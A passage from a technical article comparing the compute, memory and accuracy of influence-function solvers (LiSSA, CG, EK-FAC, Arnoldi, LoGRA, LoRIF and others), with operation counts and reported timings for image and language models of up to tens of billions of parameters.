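Reducing λ by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the number of LiSSA steps needed by 100, but the number of CG iterations by only 10. It can also increase the sampling error, because the limit contains 1/λ, although the value of a also falls if the solution shifts towards flatter directions.

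Scoring all 1.28 million images takes one gradient per image. If a matrix-vector product for one image takes as much compute as 1.7 gradients, the CG solve at λ = 5 takes about 44 times as much compute as the scoring, and the LiSSA solve takes about 5% as much. CG on a fixed subsample of 10,000 images would take about a third as much compute as the scoring, but its answer would be exact only for the subsample's curvature.

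### A language model with 7 billion parameters

A forward pass through a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. Computing a gradient requires one of each, so it takes about six. Klochkov and Liu's Gauss-Newton product requires three forward passes and one backward pass, so it takes about ten.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 512-token text, one matrix-vector product takes 10 × 7 × 10⁹ × 512, or about 3.6 × 10¹³, operations. A LiSSA run of 1,000 steps with one text per step takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. Computing the gradient of one text takes about 2.2 × 10¹³ operations, so scanning a million texts takes about 2 × 10¹⁹, or about 600 times as many as the LiSSA run.

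Four A100 GPUs might sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on this work. At that rate, the solve would take 72 seconds and the scan 12 hours, so for one query with strong damping, a faster solver would hardly change the total time.

Klochkov and Liu recommend 1,000 steps for Llama at λ = 5, but weaker damping requires more. At λ = 0.05, the solve would need about 100,000 steps and 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is a sixth of the computation for the scan and would take two hours at the same rate. Extra hardware would also speed up the solve less than the scan, because each LiSSA step needs the result of the previous one, while the gradients in a scan are independent. With a hundred times as many GPUs, the scan could finish in about seven minutes, but a solve that uses one short text per step would not speed up nearly as much.

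### Memory

LiSSA stores the query gradient, the current estimate and the latest product, each as large as the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters in 32-bit precision, each vector takes 28 GB, so the model and the three vectors take 112 GB before counting the activations. CG stores four vectors (an estimate, a residual, a search direction and a product), for a total of 140 GB. Either solver needs more than one 80 GB GPU and fits on four.

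EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of G, can need more memory than either solver. For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, its eigenvectors and curvature estimates take three times as much space as the weights. They take 5.25 times as much if the layer has four times as many inputs as outputs, or the reverse. Grosse and colleagues had to split these matrices into smaller blocks for their model with 52 billion parameters, which slightly reduced accuracy. Memory therefore doesn't explain why EK-FAC replaced LiSSA on large models.

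### FastIF and the cost of scanning

*FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to speed up influence queries on language models, kept LiSSA and mainly reduced the number of training examples scored per query. The model was BERT-base, fine-tuned on about 390,000 sentence pairs, with its first nine layers frozen, leaving 14.7 million trainable parameters. For each query, *FastIF* scored only the training examples whose internal representations in the model were closest to the query's. It also replaced LiSSA's usual large batches with very small ones, down to a single example, and ran up to four repeats, in parallel if several GPUs were available.

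| Examples scored | Usual LiSSA settings, one GPU | Faster settings, one GPU | Faster settings, four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 390,000 | over 2 hours | not reported | not reported |
| 10,000 | 14.7 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10.9 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The fastest combination was about 82 times as fast as the original, mostly because it scored fewer examples. With the usual settings, scoring 9,000 more examples added 3.8 minutes, or 0.025 seconds each. At that rate, a full scan would take 2.7 hours. The LiSSA solve would take about 10.5 minutes, or only about 6% of the original method's total time. With just 1,000 examples to score, the solve took nearly all the time, and the faster LiSSA settings made much difference only in that case.

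The filter also missed many influential examples. The nearest 50,000 contained about 60% of the examples that a full scan ranked as most influential, and the nearest 5,000 contained about 20%. The fastest setting used only the nearest 1,000, so it probably missed more than four-fifths of the most influential examples. That may be enough to find a few useful examples, but not to list the top ones reliably.

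Grosse and colleagues faced the same problem at a much larger scale. Scanning an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining the model, which they estimated at millions of dollars. One of their solutions was to score only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter biased the results towards word overlap and could hide the abstract connections they were looking for.

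Their other solution was to share one scan among many queries, since a training example's gradient is the same for every query. The program has to keep every query's s in memory during the scan, and each one is as large as the part of the model under study. They therefore compressed each layer's part of s to a rank-32 matrix, which barely changed the scores and let them process hundreds of queries together. They scanned at least 10 million texts this way.

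When queries share a scan, the solver accounts for a larger share of the total computation. In the 7-billion-parameter example, one LiSSA solve takes 1/600 as much computation as scanning a million texts, so the solves for 600 queries take as much as the scan they share.

### Processing the curvature once

LiSSA and CG multiply G by vectors that depend on the query gradient, so the products computed for one query can't be reused directly for the next. Q queries need Q solves, unless the user only wants their average score. The methods that replaced LiSSA on large models instead build an easily inverted approximation of the curvature and reuse it for every query on the same model.

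Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, did this with Arnoldi iteration, a classical method for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalues:

1. Start from a random vector and multiply it by H repeatedly, using a random batch each time. After each product, remove the components along all earlier vectors.
2. Express H in terms of the resulting vectors, typically 200 of them. This gives a small matrix whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors are easy to calculate.
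3. Keep the eigenvectors wⱼ with the largest eigenvalues aⱼ in absolute value.
4. For any query, approximate the influence score as Σⱼ (v · wⱼ)(gᵢ · wⱼ)/aⱼ.

Only the last step depends on the query. Forward-mode differentiation computes each dot product gᵢ · wⱼ directly, so the program never has to store a full gradient.

The method was tested on a network with 800,000 parameters, trained on MNIST images, some of which had wrong labels. To find the wrong labels, each image was scored by its influence on its own loss. This scoring is the worst case for LiSSA because every image needs its own solve.

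| Method | Scoring time | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 s | 95.0% |
| Arnoldi, 10 eigenvectors | 0.2 s | 84.0% |
| Arnoldi, 100 eigenvectors | 1.9 s | 92.9% |
| Gradient dot products, final parameters | 5 s | 94.0% |

Schioppa and colleagues report speedups of three to four orders of magnitude over LiSSA. These figures exclude the one-off Arnoldi computation, which took 353 seconds. Including it reduces the speedup to a factor of about 14 for this batch of scores, although it would grow if the Arnoldi result were reused for more scores. Plain dot products were nearly as accurate as LiSSA without using curvature, so accuracy on this task is weak evidence of which method solves the linear system well.

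The one-off computation was still practical for larger models. It took 15 hours for an image transformer with 300 million parameters. It took 139 minutes for a translation model, and the program then scored 2.2 million sentence pairs per hour.

Arnoldi iteration is less suitable for models with billions of parameters because it has to store every earlier vector. Storing 200 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model would take 5.6 terabytes in 32-bit precision. The method also discards the flat directions, which raised the LDS in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

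### EK-FAC against LiSSA

EK-FAC avoids both problems by storing a compact approximation of every direction in each layer. Grosse and colleagues compared it with LiSSA on small regression and image models, using ten queries and 500 training examples per query. The two methods correlated about equally well with the PBRF, and both did better than gradient dot products. EK-FAC was "orders of magnitude faster", even including the time to fit the approximation. The accuracy results were similar for an 810-million-parameter language model.

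EK-FAC's speedup over LiSSA depends partly on how many steps LiSSA ran. Grosse and colleagues set the number of steps, T, equal to the number of data points, which would mean tens of thousands of steps on MNIST. Choosing T from λ and the largest eigenvalue might have reduced the speedup, especially with strong damping. LiSSA also had to run once for each of the ten queries, while EK-FAC needed fitting only once.

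A rough count suggests that EK-FAC would still be much faster per query. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, applying the inverse takes four multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹ operations, which is about as much computation as 11 gradients on 512-token texts. A 1,000-step LiSSA run takes about as much as 1,700 such gradients, roughly 150 times as much as applying the EK-FAC inverse.

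*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports measured running times for a small transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in the analysed layers. The times are averages over ten queries, each with 500 candidate examples.

| Method | One-off time | Time per query | Rank correlation with CG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG | none | 914 s | reference |
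| LiSSA | none | 1.25 hours | 0.52 |
| EK-FAC | 1.17 hours | 3.6 s | 0.61 |
| Gradient dot products | none | 5.8 s | 0.22 |
| Arnoldi | 3.35 hours | 235 s | 0.07 |

At these speeds, EK-FAC takes less total time than LiSSA from the first query and less than CG from the fifth. Bao and colleagues conclude that CG and LiSSA can't produce usable estimates in a practical amount of time.

That conclusion is too strong, because the times are surprisingly long for such a small model. By the operation count used above, 1,000 LiSSA steps on 512-token texts would take about 8 × 10¹² operations, which a modern GPU can complete in about a second. The 1.25 hours must therefore come from many more steps, larger batches, repeated solves or slow code. CG and LiSSA should also agree closely if they solve the same system accurately, so a rank correlation of 0.52 suggests that at least one of them had not converged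 or that they used different settings. The experiment is better evidence that reusing curvature helps than it is of the minimum time a good solve needs.

By 2023, appliedAI, which maintains the influence-function library pyDVL, considered iterative solvers effective on medium-sized models but impractical for models with billions of parameters.

### LiSSA on 7-billion-parameter models

Klochkov and Liu challenged this view in 2024. They report that their code can run LiSSA on language models with 7 billion parameters on one machine with four A100 GPUs. The operation count above supports this claim, since it implies that a 1,000-step solve would take little more than a minute under good conditions. However, they don't give a running time, and their influence scores for language models come from the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT.

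They also say that LiSSA is feasible on large models if the damping is large enough. As with OPT, their damping of λ = 5 is larger than nearly all of the eigenvalues for Llama, where at most 8,000 of the 7 billion can exceed it. The solve is feasible largely because it corrects for only a tiny fraction of the directions.

Choosing LiSSA's settings takes additional computation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the random sketch that estimates the largest eigenvalue takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, as much as 125 LiSSA solves. This matters little for thousands of queries, but it removes much of LiSSA's advantage for only a few. Power iteration would probably take much less computation.

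Klochkov and Liu suggest using LiSSA to check faster approximations, which takes only a few queries. They don't recommend it as the default method.

### Practice in 2026

LiSSA remains in use for small models, such as the 10.5-million-parameter traffic model of Attari and colleagues. At that size, a solve takes little time, and LiSSA, unlike EK-FAC, doesn't need special code for each type of layer. ASTRA also uses iterative steps but starts them from an EK-FAC solution, for users who want more accuracy than EK-FAC alone provides.

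Recent work on language models concentrates on the scan over training gradients. Even with EK-FAC, a program has to either store these gradients or recompute them for each new batch of queries. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, point out that one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB in half precision. A million such gradients would take 16 petabytes.

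The usual solution is to compress each gradient before storing it. LoGRA, a widely used method, multiplies each layer's gradient matrix on both sides by small random matrices, which leaves far fewer numbers to store. LoGRA estimates the curvature from these compressed gradients and inverts it once for each layer. A new query needs only its own compressed gradient and dot products with the stored ones. *LoRIF* compresses the stored gradients further by saving each one as a product of two thin matrices, and keeps only the main directions of the curvature.

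The *LoRIF* experiments on GPT-2 small, with 487 queries and about 233,000 training examples, show how much time stored gradients save.

| Method | Storage | Time for all queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, large | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, small | 16.6 GiB | 26 s | 0.21 |
| Dot products of compressed gradients | 575 GiB | 210 s | 0.06 |

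EK-FAC was a faster alternative to LiSSA and is now the slow but accurate reference for newer methods. LoGRA spends most of its query time loading gradients from disk, so its speed depends largely on how much it stores. Curvature still matters after compression, since LoGRA's LDS is about five times that of dot products on gradients of the same size. Query time excludes the initial pass that computes and stores the gradients, which someone with only one batch of queries would also have to count.

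The same approach works on much larger models. With LoRIF, 1,000 queries took 36 to 470 seconds on OLMo-3-7B, depending on the amount of storage, and 222 to 844 seconds on Apertus-70B with up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining models of this size many times is impractical, so the experiments instead measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose after one further training step on the highest-ranked examples. LoRIF beat LoGRA on this test at both sizes when it had enough storage. The test measures whether the top examples are useful, but not whether the scores would predict the effect of removing them.

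Heo and colleagues reduce storage further by keeping only the sign of each compressed coordinate, plus one scale per layer. They choose the coordinates using EK-FAC and the training gradients. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, their method used less than 16 KB per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. A million examples would fit in 16 GB, the same space as one uncompressed gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model. But the reference scores for these large models came from EK-FAC, so errors in EK-FAC itself would not show up in the comparison.

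Iterative solving is still practical for language models when one solve is enough. Choosing fine-tuning data often requires only each example's total influence on a validation set, which takes a single solve for the average validation gradient. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut and avoids backpropagation, which can take more than 12 times as much memory as a forward pass on a 13-billion-parameter model. It minimises approximately the same quadratic function as LiSSA, estimating the function's gradient from changes in the loss along random directions.

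He and colleagues report that the selected data were competitive with those from other methods, with much lower peak memory and similar computation time. This doesn't show that they solved the linear system accurately. A gradient estimated from K random directions has an expected squared error of about p/K times the gradient's squared length, which is very large for a model with billions of parameters. A very noisy estimate may still be good enough to select a useful subset, because errors in individual scores matter less for that than for explaining a particular answer.
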